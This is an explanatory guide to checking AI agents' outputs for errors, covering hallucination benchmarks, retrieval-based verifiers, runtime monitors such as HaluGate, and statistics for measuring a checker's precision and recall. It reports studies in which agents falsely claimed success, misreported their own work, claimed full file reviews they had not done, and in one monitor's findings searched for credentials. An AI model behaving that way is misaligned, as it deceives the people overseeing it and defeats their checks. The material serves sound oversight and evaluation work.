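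In the text tests of HALUCHECK, a benchmark presented in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models had to decide from memory, without reference documents, whether each text contained an error. The researchers had language models insert the errors into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. Some changes were tiny. In a passage about a popular song, a run of 29 weeks became 28, and the record number 20-1637 became 20-1638.

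The benchmark also contains records of agent runs with one altered step. In that step, the agent may assume something without basis, call a tool with the wrong arguments, or misreport a result, such as giving an author's ID as 8 when the tool returned 5. The evidence the model needs is in the run itself.

Half of the items in both tests contain an error, and "uncertain" earns half a point, so guessing scores about 50%.

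| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Agent runs, English | Agent runs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 49.9% |

These include the best score in every column. The benchmark didn't test Claude models or GPT-6 Astra.

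The models missed moderate errors more often than subtle ones. On average, they caught 87.5% of texts with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle errors. The texts with subtle errors may have been easier than intended because some also contain an invented detail. Finding the exact wrong words was harder than detecting that a text had an error. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 out of 100 at finding the wrong words, and GPT-5.4 scored 43.

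On agent runs, the models missed planning errors more often than wrong tool calls or misreported results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% on the Chinese runs, which suggests that it flagged all of them.

Inserted errors are a reasonable stand-in for natural ones in text but a poor one in agent runs. Across the 14 models, accuracy on English texts with inserted errors correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on texts with natural errors. The correlation was only 0.17 for agent runs, so a high score on runs with inserted errors doesn't show that a model will judge real runs well.

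Search results improved the text scores of five Qwen3 models. Without search, models that made fewer factual errors in their own writing were also better at locating errors in Chinese texts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both tasks depend on the same stored knowledge. If so, a model that rechecks its own answer without documents will often miss the facts it got wrong.

### Outdated and conflicting passages

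A verifier can also accept a wrong claim because a reference document is out of date. If last year's sale terms, which allowed 30 days, are still in the shop's collection, the search may return them, and the model will label the agent's wrong claim of 30 days as supported.

Search programs are bad at telling current facts from outdated ones. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) tested six embedding models on pairs of contradictory facts, one current and one outdated. The models ranked the current fact higher in only 46% to 56% of pairs, which is close to chance. The test covered the memory of AI agents, but policy pages pose the same difficulty because two versions may differ in a single number. If each document is stored with the dates on which it was valid, the checker can exclude expired versions before it searches.

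If the search returns both versions, the checker needs a rule for conflicts. The instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) tell the model to answer "not enough evidence" when some sources support a claim and others contradict it. The checker tested by Pavlíček and colleagues has a separate verdict, "conflicting evidence", which is more useful to a reviewer because it shows there are two passages to compare.

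However, models rarely use such a verdict correctly. With the full AVeriTeC collection, the simple checker recognized only one of six claims with conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a recent public competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence.

### How errors accumulate

A checker that treats "not found" as an error raises many false flags on a long answer, even if its search is fairly reliable. Suppose an answer contains 40 true claims and two false ones, and retrieval finds no evidence for 10% of the true claims. The checker then raises four false flags. If it also catches both false claims, only two of its six flags are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 33%.

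If each true claim has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged, an answer with 40 true claims has a 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of getting no false flags. In practice, false flags tend to cluster because claims about the same subject often depend on the same document, so some answers would get none while others would get a dozen.

The other steps add errors of their own. Suppose the splitter preserves the meaning of 99% of claims, the search finds evidence for 90%, and the model recognizes the support in 95% of the remaining cases:

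0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.846

About 34 of the 40 true claims pass and six are falsely flagged. This calculation slightly overestimates the false flags, because a claim can sometimes pass despite an error at an earlier step. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the checker made 27 errors on Wikipedia claims with known evidence when it used the small collections and 27 when it used the full one, although the full one provided complete evidence for 18 fewer claims. Other passages may have provided enough evidence, or the model may have relied on memory.

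### When to answer "not found"

Treating "not found" as a separate verdict, like "no record" for figures, leaves the four true claims without evidence unresolved instead of flagged.

The drawback is that invented claims also become unresolved, because documents rarely contradict a claim that nobody has made before. If the agent had added that "our courier delivers before noon" and no policy page mentioned delivery times, the verdict would be "not found", the same as for the true statement about the refund. Somebody has to look up both. At three minutes each, four unresolved claims add 12 minutes to the review of one answer.

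The third verdict also makes scores harder to interpret. HALUCHECK includes descriptions of invented people and things. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the English ones and flagged the rest. It accepted none, but its recall was 53.4% because each "uncertain" counts as half a flag. GPT-5 Mini flagged 93.4% and was uncertain about the rest, for a recall of 96.7%. GPT-5 Mini's answers are more useful if the subjects really are invented, but a model working from memory can't easily tell an invented person from an obscure one.

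A more informative verdict also records why the checker found nothing. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which audits the stored memories of AI agents, labels a result "unresolved" rather than "unsupported" if the search reached its limit on the number of passages and the evidence was insufficient. The lamp's refund belongs in this category, and a second search with different words might settle it.

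A shop with only a few policy pages can avoid the problem by giving the model all of them with every claim. A result of "not found" then means either that the pages don't cover the claim or that the model overlooked the passage, and a reviewer can quickly find out which by reading the pages.

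## Running the checks on live traffic

The checks differ so much in speed and cost that a working system has to run them at different times. A program can trace a figure in milliseconds, but DeepFact-Eval, the research-report checker from the previous section, costs about $46 to run on a report with 40 claims. The table shows a sensible order for the checks, using the shop's March report as the example.

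| When | What runs | What it finds in the March report |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool goes live and after every change | Tests of the tool's description | `list_orders` returns 100 orders for March, but daily requests return 1,240 |
| During the run, before an action | Exact checks of the tool call's arguments | Nothing, because the agent only reads data |
| On every answer, before delivery | Exact checks against the log and the ledger | No record of the 6.2%, and $79.10 in the ledger instead of $84.37 |
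| On selected answers, or after delivery | A language model reads the answer with its evidence | Possibly the 100 rows next to a count of 1,240 |

The tests in the first row save the most work. One failed test would keep `list_orders` out of service until a developer fixed it, while the later checks have to catch the same fault in every report. The software should also check the tool list's fingerprint at the start of each run and withhold any changed tool until it passes the tests again.

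Exact checks take so little computation that they can run on every answer. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check that recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failed runs and flagged none of 63 healthy ones. Adding a second check, which confirms that the agent made every required call, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. On 120 later runs, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false flags. With only 127 healthy runs in total, the true false-flag rate could still be about 2%. The tasks also suited these checks, whereas many questions to a live agent have no total to recalculate and no fixed list of required calls.

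Dubey also built a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like. It caught 54% of failures but flagged 17% of healthy runs, and it needs to be recalibrated whenever the model changes. When calibrated on one small model, it flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs.

### Choosing answers for the slower check

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that one call to a language-model judge takes about four seconds. A shop whose agent gives 10,000 answers a day would need 11 hours of model time to judge them all, or 33 minutes to judge 5%. The paper's own detector takes 1.19 milliseconds and looks for "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task that failed. On the tau2-bench benchmark, it found 51% of these cases while flagging 5% of runs. The strongest judge found 6% at the same flag rate.

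The paper calls its detector "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor", so it is best used to pick which answers a judge or a person reads. The detector misses about half of the cases at that rate, so the team should also review a random sample of the other answers. Otherwise, the team can't learn what the detector misses.

Using a faster check for some queries lowers computing costs but makes detection less reliable. In *HalluScan* (2026), sending 40% of queries to a fast check cut computing costs by a factor of 1.7 compared with using the best method on every query. The estimated AUC fell from 0.688 to 0.634, and neither value is far above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

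A judge also detects some kinds of failure poorly. Dubey's analysis assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 2% of healthy cases, but Dubey measured rates of 55% and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool content. The statistical monitor caught all the cases with corrupted tool content, so using both works better than using either alone.

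Some products check answers only after delivery. Eom and Biswas describe one such service in *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*. It combines a judge with fixed rules and flags problems "within minutes". By then the user may have acted on the answer, so the service records who received it so that the company can send a correction.

### What the log must keep

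| Check | The log must keep | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing figures | Tool results as the model received them, calculations, any declared sources, and which program wrote each file | An invented figure looks the same as one whose record is missing |
| Tool descriptions | The exact description and schema the model received, with a version or fingerprint | Nobody can tell which past answers relied on a faulty description |
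| Claimed actions | Calls that ran, with arguments, status and time | No check can confirm or refute "I've emailed you the receipt" |
| Reference records | The record's identifier and definition, and the date of the data | A later correction to the ledger looks like the agent's error |
| Reference documents | The passages the checker read and the version of each document | Nobody can tell an outdated policy from a misread one |
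| Memory | The run that wrote each entry, its evidence, and the runs that read it | Nobody can find the answers that a false entry affected |
| All checks | The checker's version, its thresholds and every verdict, including "no verdict" | A check that never ran looks the same as one that found nothing |

The last row is easy to neglect. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, also develops the Semantic Router, which decides which model handles each request. In its notes on a June release, vLLM (2026) lists "Which config version produced this behavior?" among the questions an operator must be able to answer. The same release fixed a database fault that could leave the router's dashboard empty without warning. Similarly, an empty list of flags could mean that the checks never ran, unless the log shows that they did.

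### HaluGate

In December 2025, the project introduced HaluGate, a detector inside the router that compares answers with tool results. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 meters, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall. HaluGate processes the exchange in four steps.

1. **Classify the request.** A small model called Sentinel reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs a fact check. Requests for poems, opinions or code skip the remaining steps.
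2. **Collect the evidence.** The router extracts the tool results from the conversation. If there are none, it labels the answer "unverified" and stops.
3. **Mark unsupported words.** A second model reads the tool results, the question and the answer, and scores each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. It marks those with a score of at least 0.8 and joins neighboring ones into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
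4. **Explain each span.** A third model decides whether the tool results contradict the span, support it or do neither. If they support it, the router drops the flag.

Sentinel's developers measured its accuracy at 96.4% on validation data. The token detector alone has an F1 score of 59%, and they say that it misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The explanation step can remove false flags but can't recover hallucinations the detector missed, so the full pipeline misses at least as many as the detector does.

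vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole pipeline. The project's white paper, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, still listed HaluGate's results on standard benchmarks as "under preparation" in June 2026.

The reported delay is 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, and both totals are sums of the components' figures. They understate the delay for agents with long tool results, because the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 on 16,000. vLLM reports a 72.2% efficiency gain from skipping the 35% of requests that need no check. This is also doubtful, because skipping those requests saves about 35% of the work unless they are unusually long.

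Later timings from the same project vary widely. Liu and colleagues report a median of 55 milliseconds for the fact-check classifier on an A100 graphics processor, compared with the original 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. For requests of about 500 tokens, vLLM measured 22 milliseconds for the whole router path with a graphics processor and 853 to 1,053 milliseconds without one. These figures come from different models and hardware, so a company should time the checks on its own machines.

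Newer detectors handle longer evidence. The model card for *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector* reports a test on 337 examples averaging 17,550 tokens. An older detector with an 8,000-token limit truncated the text in 95% of them and found under 6% of the hallucinations, while the new one found 55%. Another model, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, succeeds the design that inspired HaluGate's detector. Its developers report an F1 score of 0.60 for identifying incorrect spans in coding agents' answers, compared with 0.22 for a 550-billion-parameter model used as a judge, which flagged too much correct code.

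Sentinel leaves a gap in coverage because it classifies only the request. Its model card, llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, lists coding and pure math among the tasks that need no check. A request to "write a cheerful summary of March sales" might also skip the check as creative writing, although the answer would contain figures. It is safer to run the exact checks whenever an agent's answer contains a figure or a claim that the agent took an action, whatever the user asked for.

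### Responding to a flag

When HaluGate flags an answer, it can block the answer, add a warning to the text, put the warning in the response headers, or only log the flag. A warning in the headers leaves the answer unchanged, so users see the warning only if the application displays it.

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer or action | Payments, deletions, outgoing emails | Delays correct work |
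| Ask the agent to revise | Wrong values and missing calls, when the agent can get the right data | Introduces new errors |
| Remove the figure | Details the answer can do without | Loses a correct figure |
| Mark it unverified | Drafts and answers that the user can check | The user ignores the mark |
| Send it to a person | Irreversible actions and conflicts between records | Takes time |

Software that removes an unsupported figure should remove the whole claim. If it deletes only "6.2%" from the order report, the answer still states that the average was higher than in February, and no record supports that either.

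The choice between holding an answer and letting it through depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of the check's flags that are right, *L* the loss if something wrong goes through, and *D* the loss from delaying something correct. If the review catches the error, holding pays when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

Suppose a delay costs the shop $5. If a wrong refund would lose $495, holding flagged refunds saves money when more than 1% of the flags are right. For a wrong chat answer that costs only $2 to correct, the threshold is 71%, so a warning is usually better.

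For irreversible actions, the check has to come before the tool call. An agent may send an email or make a payment partway through its run, so flagging the final answer would be too late. The software can intercept such calls, compare their arguments with the user's request and the evidence, and hold any that fail. Calls that only read data can go ahead.

Revision works best when the agent gathers information again. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step that had gathered information and reran it from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73% with about one extra model call per run. The most effective instructions named the failed check but gave no values. Rolling back a run can't undo actions such as sending an email, so the method suits runs that have only read data.

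*TruthLens* (2025), vLLM Semantic Router's proposal for automatic revision, acknowledges that a model without the right information may just produce a different error. As in Vibe-Trading, the revised answer should therefore go through the same checks, with a limit on the number of attempts.

A person reviewing a flagged claim should see it next to the evidence. In an example from Eom and Biswas, an answer gives the fee for returning a couch as $50, and the reviewer sees it beside the source passage, which gives the fee as $200.

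### False statements in memory

Many agents save notes that later runs can read. Suppose the shop's agent saves "average order value in March: $84.37", and a manager later asks about April, when the average was $80.00. The agent compares the two figures and reports a fall of 5.2%. According to the ledger, the March average was $79.10, so the average actually rose by 1.1%.

The new run's log shows that the agent read $84.37, so a tracing check will find a record of the figure. But the evidence that it covers only 100 orders is in the old run's log. The agent should save a link to the original tool result with each note, and the checker should follow that link instead of accepting the note as evidence.

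A false memory entry is also easier to stop before the agent saves it. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes entries that a memory system invented from inferences it stored as facts, such as "User has anxiety disorder" based on a passing remark. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a check that should catch both kinds. The check matches each proposed entry with the most relevant turn of the conversation and keeps the entry if that turn supports it. Otherwise, it splits the entry into single facts and tests each one, and a language model corrects or discards those that fail.

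*ConsistencyGate* (2026) instead asks the model several times whether a fact is right and saves it only if average support is high enough. This could catch a random invention, but probably not the $84.37, because the same 100 rows would lead the model to support that figure every time.

Stricter checks can also reject valid entries, and experiments in *Memory Is a Derivation* showed that this can deprive later tasks of information they need. It is therefore better to quarantine a doubtful entry than to delete it, because a reviewer can still release it.

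The memory system that Liu and colleagues describe for vLLM's router doesn't check whether statements are true before saving them. It stores each question and answer directly, except for greetings and very short replies. By default, it also stores the last five turns together after every third turn, so a false statement in a long conversation ends up in memory two or three times. When the system retrieves entries, filters remove duplicates and suspected attacks and favor recent entries, but they don't check for truth either.

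If a false entry gets into an agent's memory, somebody has to find all its copies and the runs that read them. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance for users of Amazon's agent services, recommends flagging everything the agent saved in the same session and alerting other agents that share the memory. Amazon's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, so whoever investigates still has a record of them.

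### Starting in shadow mode

A new checker can first run in shadow mode, where it records its verdicts but doesn't change any answers. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), an operator's account of a checker in a production agent system, recommends deciding in advance what results would justify letting the checker change answers. Otherwise the team might adjust the standard to fit the data.

That checker caught every failure in the operator's records of past incidents but none of the four cases held back for testing. Four cases are too few to estimate recall reliably, but the misses show that a perfect score on known failures is weak evidence that a checker will catch new ones. Too few failures occurred during the live trial to determine how well it does so.

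The checker also caused ten incidents. It reported a defect that didn't exist and made two false accusations, and in one deployment it did nothing and no alert went out. The operators found two of the ten when they tested the mechanism for switching the checker on. A team can guard against a silent failure by regularly sending a known false answer through the system and confirming that the checker flags it.

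## False flags and missed errors

The share of a checker's flags that are right depends on how often the agent is wrong, as well as on the check itself. A team that has run a checker in shadow mode for a month therefore can't tell from a good benchmark score whether its flags are worth acting on.

Let π be the error rate, meaning the share of claims that are wrong, *R* the check's recall and *F* its false-positive rate. Among *N* claims, the check raises π*R* × *N* right flags and (1 − π)*F* × *N* false ones. The PPV is the share of flags that are right, so *N* cancels out:

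PPV = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 claims, 3% of which are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Passed | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 33%. Even so, a flagged claim is about 50 times as likely to be wrong as one that passed.

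Dividing the number of correct flags by the number of false ones gives a simpler formula, π/(1 − π) × *R*/*F*. The check affects only *R*/*F*, which is 16 here. A team can therefore rank two checks by *R*/*F* without knowing the error rate, but it needs the error rate to predict how many flags will be correct. The next table keeps recall at 80%.

| Error rate | PPV if *F* is 5% | PPV if *F* is 1% |
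|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 3% | 33% | 71% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 30% | 87% | 97% |

If a better model reduces the agent's error rate from 3% to 1%, the share of flags that are real errors (the PPV) falls from 33% to 14%. Reviewers may think the check has broken, although it works as before.

Benchmarks usually contain far more errors than real work does, so a tool's flags are more likely to be right on a benchmark than in real use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for made-up citations. In its main test set, 54% of the citations were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6% of those and 16.1% of the valid ones, so about 87% of its flags were right. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of faulty citations in papers submitted to a conference, and at that rate only about 10% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent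 tool by this measure, would reach 16%, but it missed more than half of the faulty citations.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to three citation databases raised its recall from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a citation only if all the databases lack it or its details conflict with a record. They also built a two-stage system that sends only uncertain cases to a language model. It had a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Even at those rates, if 2% of citations had errors, only 35% of the flagged citations would have one. They regard these results as an upper bound because they developed the first stage alongside the benchmark.

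### Flags per answer

Users read whole answers, so a rate per claim can be misleading. If every correct claim has the same independent chance *F* of a false flag, a fully correct answer with *n* claims gets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

If a check has a false-positive rate of 2% per claim and false flags are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an answer with 30 correct claims is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. To keep false flags off 95% of such answers, the check would need a false-positive rate of 0.17% per claim.

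The same formula applies to the agent's own errors. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies and compared 77,272 claims with the companies' official documents. Fewer than 2% of each agent's claims contradicted the documents, but around 40% of the memos contained at least one such claim. The fourth column below is calculated from the first two rates, assuming errors are independent.

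| Agent | Contradicted claims | Claims per memo | Expected share of memos affected | Observed share | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.77% | 63.2 | 68% | 37% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.28% | 49.8 | 47% | 41% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 48.4 | 43% | 40% | 1.4 |
| qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 53.3 | 47% | 41% | 1.5 |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the fewest memos with errors, because its errors clustered in the same memos. About a third of its errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo said in three sections that Home Depot had not disclosed comparable sales, although the earnings release reported growth of 0.8%.

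False flags also cluster within answers, so the formula overstates how many answers contain at least one. Once the check is running, it is better to count flagged answers directly.

### How often deployed agents are wrong

A team needs its own agent's error rate to predict a check's positive predictive value (PPV). Figures from AI companies are a poor substitute, mostly because they measure something else.

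The closest match is OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a year-old chart from the time of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It gives the share of incorrect claims in real ChatGPT conversations, which was 4.5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. The example check would have a PPV of 43% at the first rate and 70% at the second. These models used web searches to answer questions, so the figures may not apply to an agent that queries a company's database.

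For newer models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, so it warns that the results should not be read as rates in ordinary use. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) uses the same kind of test. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used to estimate π.

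The Astra card also describes a simulation closer to real agent work, in which new models redid the last turn of 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A monitor flagged minor misbehavior in 13.62% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overstated confidence and false claims of success are typical examples, but the totals also include other misbehavior, such as searching for credentials. The percentages count tasks rather than claims, and a task may contain dozens of claims or none. Some of the flags may also be false.

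Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This warning is useful, but it is not precise enough to use in a calculation.

Studies of real coding sessions that rely on developers' objections have a different gap, because developers can't object to a false report that they believe. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, or roughly 18 episodes per 100 sessions, the agent had misreported its own work. A language model had first flagged 29,896 episodes, but a second pass rejected 46% of them as unsupported by the conversation.

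Tests with complete logs can catch false reports that users would miss, but the results depend on the tasks researchers choose. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 runs, it claimed a full review, and in another 213 it failed to mention the gap. This means 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. That figure is relevant to a developer whose agent reviews large sets of files, but it would greatly overestimate the rate for an agent that looks up one order at a time.

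Error rates also vary widely with the questions. In *HalluScan*, small models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of the questions in a set about everyday science and 93% of those in a set designed to provoke common misconceptions. The example check would have a PPV of 29% on the first set and over 99% on the second. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes tools for genome-design agents, reports how often models without tools invent numbers, but every request in its test demands a number that only a tool can supply. It calls the result an upper bound.

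The investment memos are probably the best recent source for written reports, but their error rate could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 8.7% of all claims. The lower figure is the rate of confirmed errors, based on people confirming 188 of 200 sampled contradictions. The higher figure assumes that another 7.4% of claims, which were checkable but not settled by the documents, were all wrong too. The example check's PPV could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 60%, assuming the claims the verifier passed were correct. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of those claims, but the paper still has placeholders where the results should be.

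Any figure can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version had higher factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures than the version released three weeks earlier.

### Measuring a check in use

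A team can label a sample of its own agent's claims instead of relying on error rates measured on other systems. The sample must include claims that passed the check, because flagged claims alone can only be used to estimate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong.

Suppose reviewers label a random 200 of the 725 flagged claims and a random 300 of the 9,275 that passed. They find 66 errors in the flagged sample and two in the passed sample. To estimate the errors in all the claims, they must weight each labeled claim by the number of claims it represents.

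| | Claims | Labeled | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 725 | 200 | 3.6 | 66 | 239 |
| Passed | 9,275 | 300 | 30.9 | 2 | 62 |

Each labeled claim's weight is the number of claims in its group divided by the number labeled in that group. Estimated recall is 239 ÷ (239 + 62), or 79%. Without the weights, it would be 66 out of 68, or 97%, because flagged claims are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

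*Dear Algo* (2026) describes this method in a live search and recommendation system, where people check an automated judge's verdicts. The audit oversamples rare verdicts and corrects for this with weights. The weights cancel out when calculating how often one verdict is right, but calculating recall requires them because it combines several groups. The labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed unanimously on only 118 of the 300 sampled pairs. Reviewers should not see the check's verdict and should use the same definition of "wrong" throughout. In *HALLMARK*, excluding real papers with a wrong detail from the definition of a hallucination changed which tool ranked first.

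Recall is harder to estimate than PPV because errors are rare among the claims that passed. Finding two errors in a sample of 300 passed claims is consistent with about 7 to 220 missed errors overall, so the true recall could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. Labeling more claims narrows the range, and so does grouping the passed claims by risk. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that people can label fewer items where an automated judge predicts their ratings well and use the saved time elsewhere. A team could sample only a few exact matches with the ledger and many figures that barely passed.

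The estimate can be valid even if the groups are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups answers by the model's stated confidence, which may be unreliable, and relies on random sampling and weights to make the estimate valid. If reviewers instead label only the claims they happen to notice, they can't use those labels to draw conclusions about the remaining claims.

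Once a team knows *R* and *F*, it can also estimate the error rate from the flags alone. The share of claims flagged is π*R* + (1 − π)*F*, so

π = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

In the example, the check flags 7.25% of claims, so the estimated error rate is (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for language-model judges, with *R* and *F* measured on human-labeled data. Small errors in these rates can change the estimate substantially. If the false-positive rate were really 6% instead of 5%, the estimated error rate would fall to 1.7%.

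Those measurements need repeating. When Kim and colleagues reran their main test four months later, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate had risen from 7.2% to 15.4%. Rewording the instructions changed the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers newer than most of those in the main test. A shop that adds products or switches its judge to a new model version should expect similar shifts.

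### Planting known errors

Natural errors are slow to collect when only a few turn up in every thousand passed claims. A team can instead insert errors into copies of real answers and count how many the check catches. The copies must stay separate from live traffic. If the check catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its recall on them is 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%.

The errors should resemble the ones the agent makes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of automated manuscript reviewers, provides a useful list of edits:

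- changing a number so that it contradicts a table elsewhere in the text
- strengthening a claim, such as turning "performs comparably" into "consistently surpasses"
- reversing a conclusion or the direction of a trend

Each planted error also needs a record of the evidence required to find it. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files their agents reviewed and listed every file and line needed to identify each one. They confirmed that a model could find the defect when given only those files, that it stopped reporting the defect after they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. Without the first test, a missed defect might have been impossible to find.

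Recall should be calculated separately for each kind of error, because an average can hide the fact that a detector misses one kind entirely. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested a model's review of a table that people had filled with data from research papers. The researchers swapped two rows and two columns, which put correct data in the wrong place. The model noticed neither swap and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. It caught one of four irrelevant text excerpts. Newer models may do better, but the test takes little effort and is worth copying, since misplaced numbers are common in agents' reports.

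Measured recall also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose a check catches 95% of planted figures that are invented and 20% of those that are misplaced. With equal numbers of each, its recall is 58%. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of the unsupported figures in their research papers had a wrong source, and with that mix recall would be 34%. Planted errors can also contain accidental clues, as those in the early version of ToolHACE did, so they can't replace a random sample of real claims.

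### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Two checks that look for the same kind of error can provide a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second check found half of the first check's errors. If it finds half of all errors, its own 50 must be half of the total, which makes 100. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors found and *m* in common,

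total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the checks found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use in product inspection.

The calculation assumes that an error found by one check is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Checks that share blind spots violate this assumption. If neither check could detect another 50 errors, the estimate would still be 100, but the checks would have missed 70 errors, not 20.

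*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) shows how large the shortfall can be. Two automated reviewers examined documents with 150 known errors. One found 56, the other found 64, and 35 were on both lists, so together they found 85. The formula estimates 102 errors in total, which would leave 17 unseen, but the reviewers had missed 65. They used different models, and two reviews by the same model together found only 64 errors. Using different models helps find more errors, but it doesn't make the checks independent.

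The estimate can also be too high when the two checks look for different kinds of error. A check on figures and a check on claimed actions will rarely find the same error, and dividing by a small overlap inflates the total. False flags would also inflate it, because they add to the two counts without adding much to the overlap, so only confirmed errors should go into the formula. For checks of the same kind, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

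### Errors that no check sees

The table shows how often each of the five kinds of check described so far catches common errors. "Often" means the check looks for that error, and "sometimes" means catching it depends on the wording or the available records.

| Error | Tracing figures | Testing tool descriptions | Comparing the answer with the log | Comparing with reference records | Comparing with reference documents |
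|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Often | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Real figure attached to the wrong thing | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Partial tool result presented as complete | No | Often | No | Sometimes | No |
| Action the agent never took | No | No | Often | No | No |
| Method the agent named but didn't use | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
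| Misstated policy | No | No | No | No | Often |
| **Omission of something the user needed** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Faulty inference from correct figures** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Prose claim that no record or document covers** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Error that the reference data repeats** | No | No | No | No | No |

**Omissions** leave nothing in the answer to check, but the detector trained on ToolHACE found most of them in data similar to its training set. An omission is much easier to detect when the request specifies what the answer must cover. Smyth and colleagues could identify unreported gaps because they had a list of the files each agent was supposed to read.

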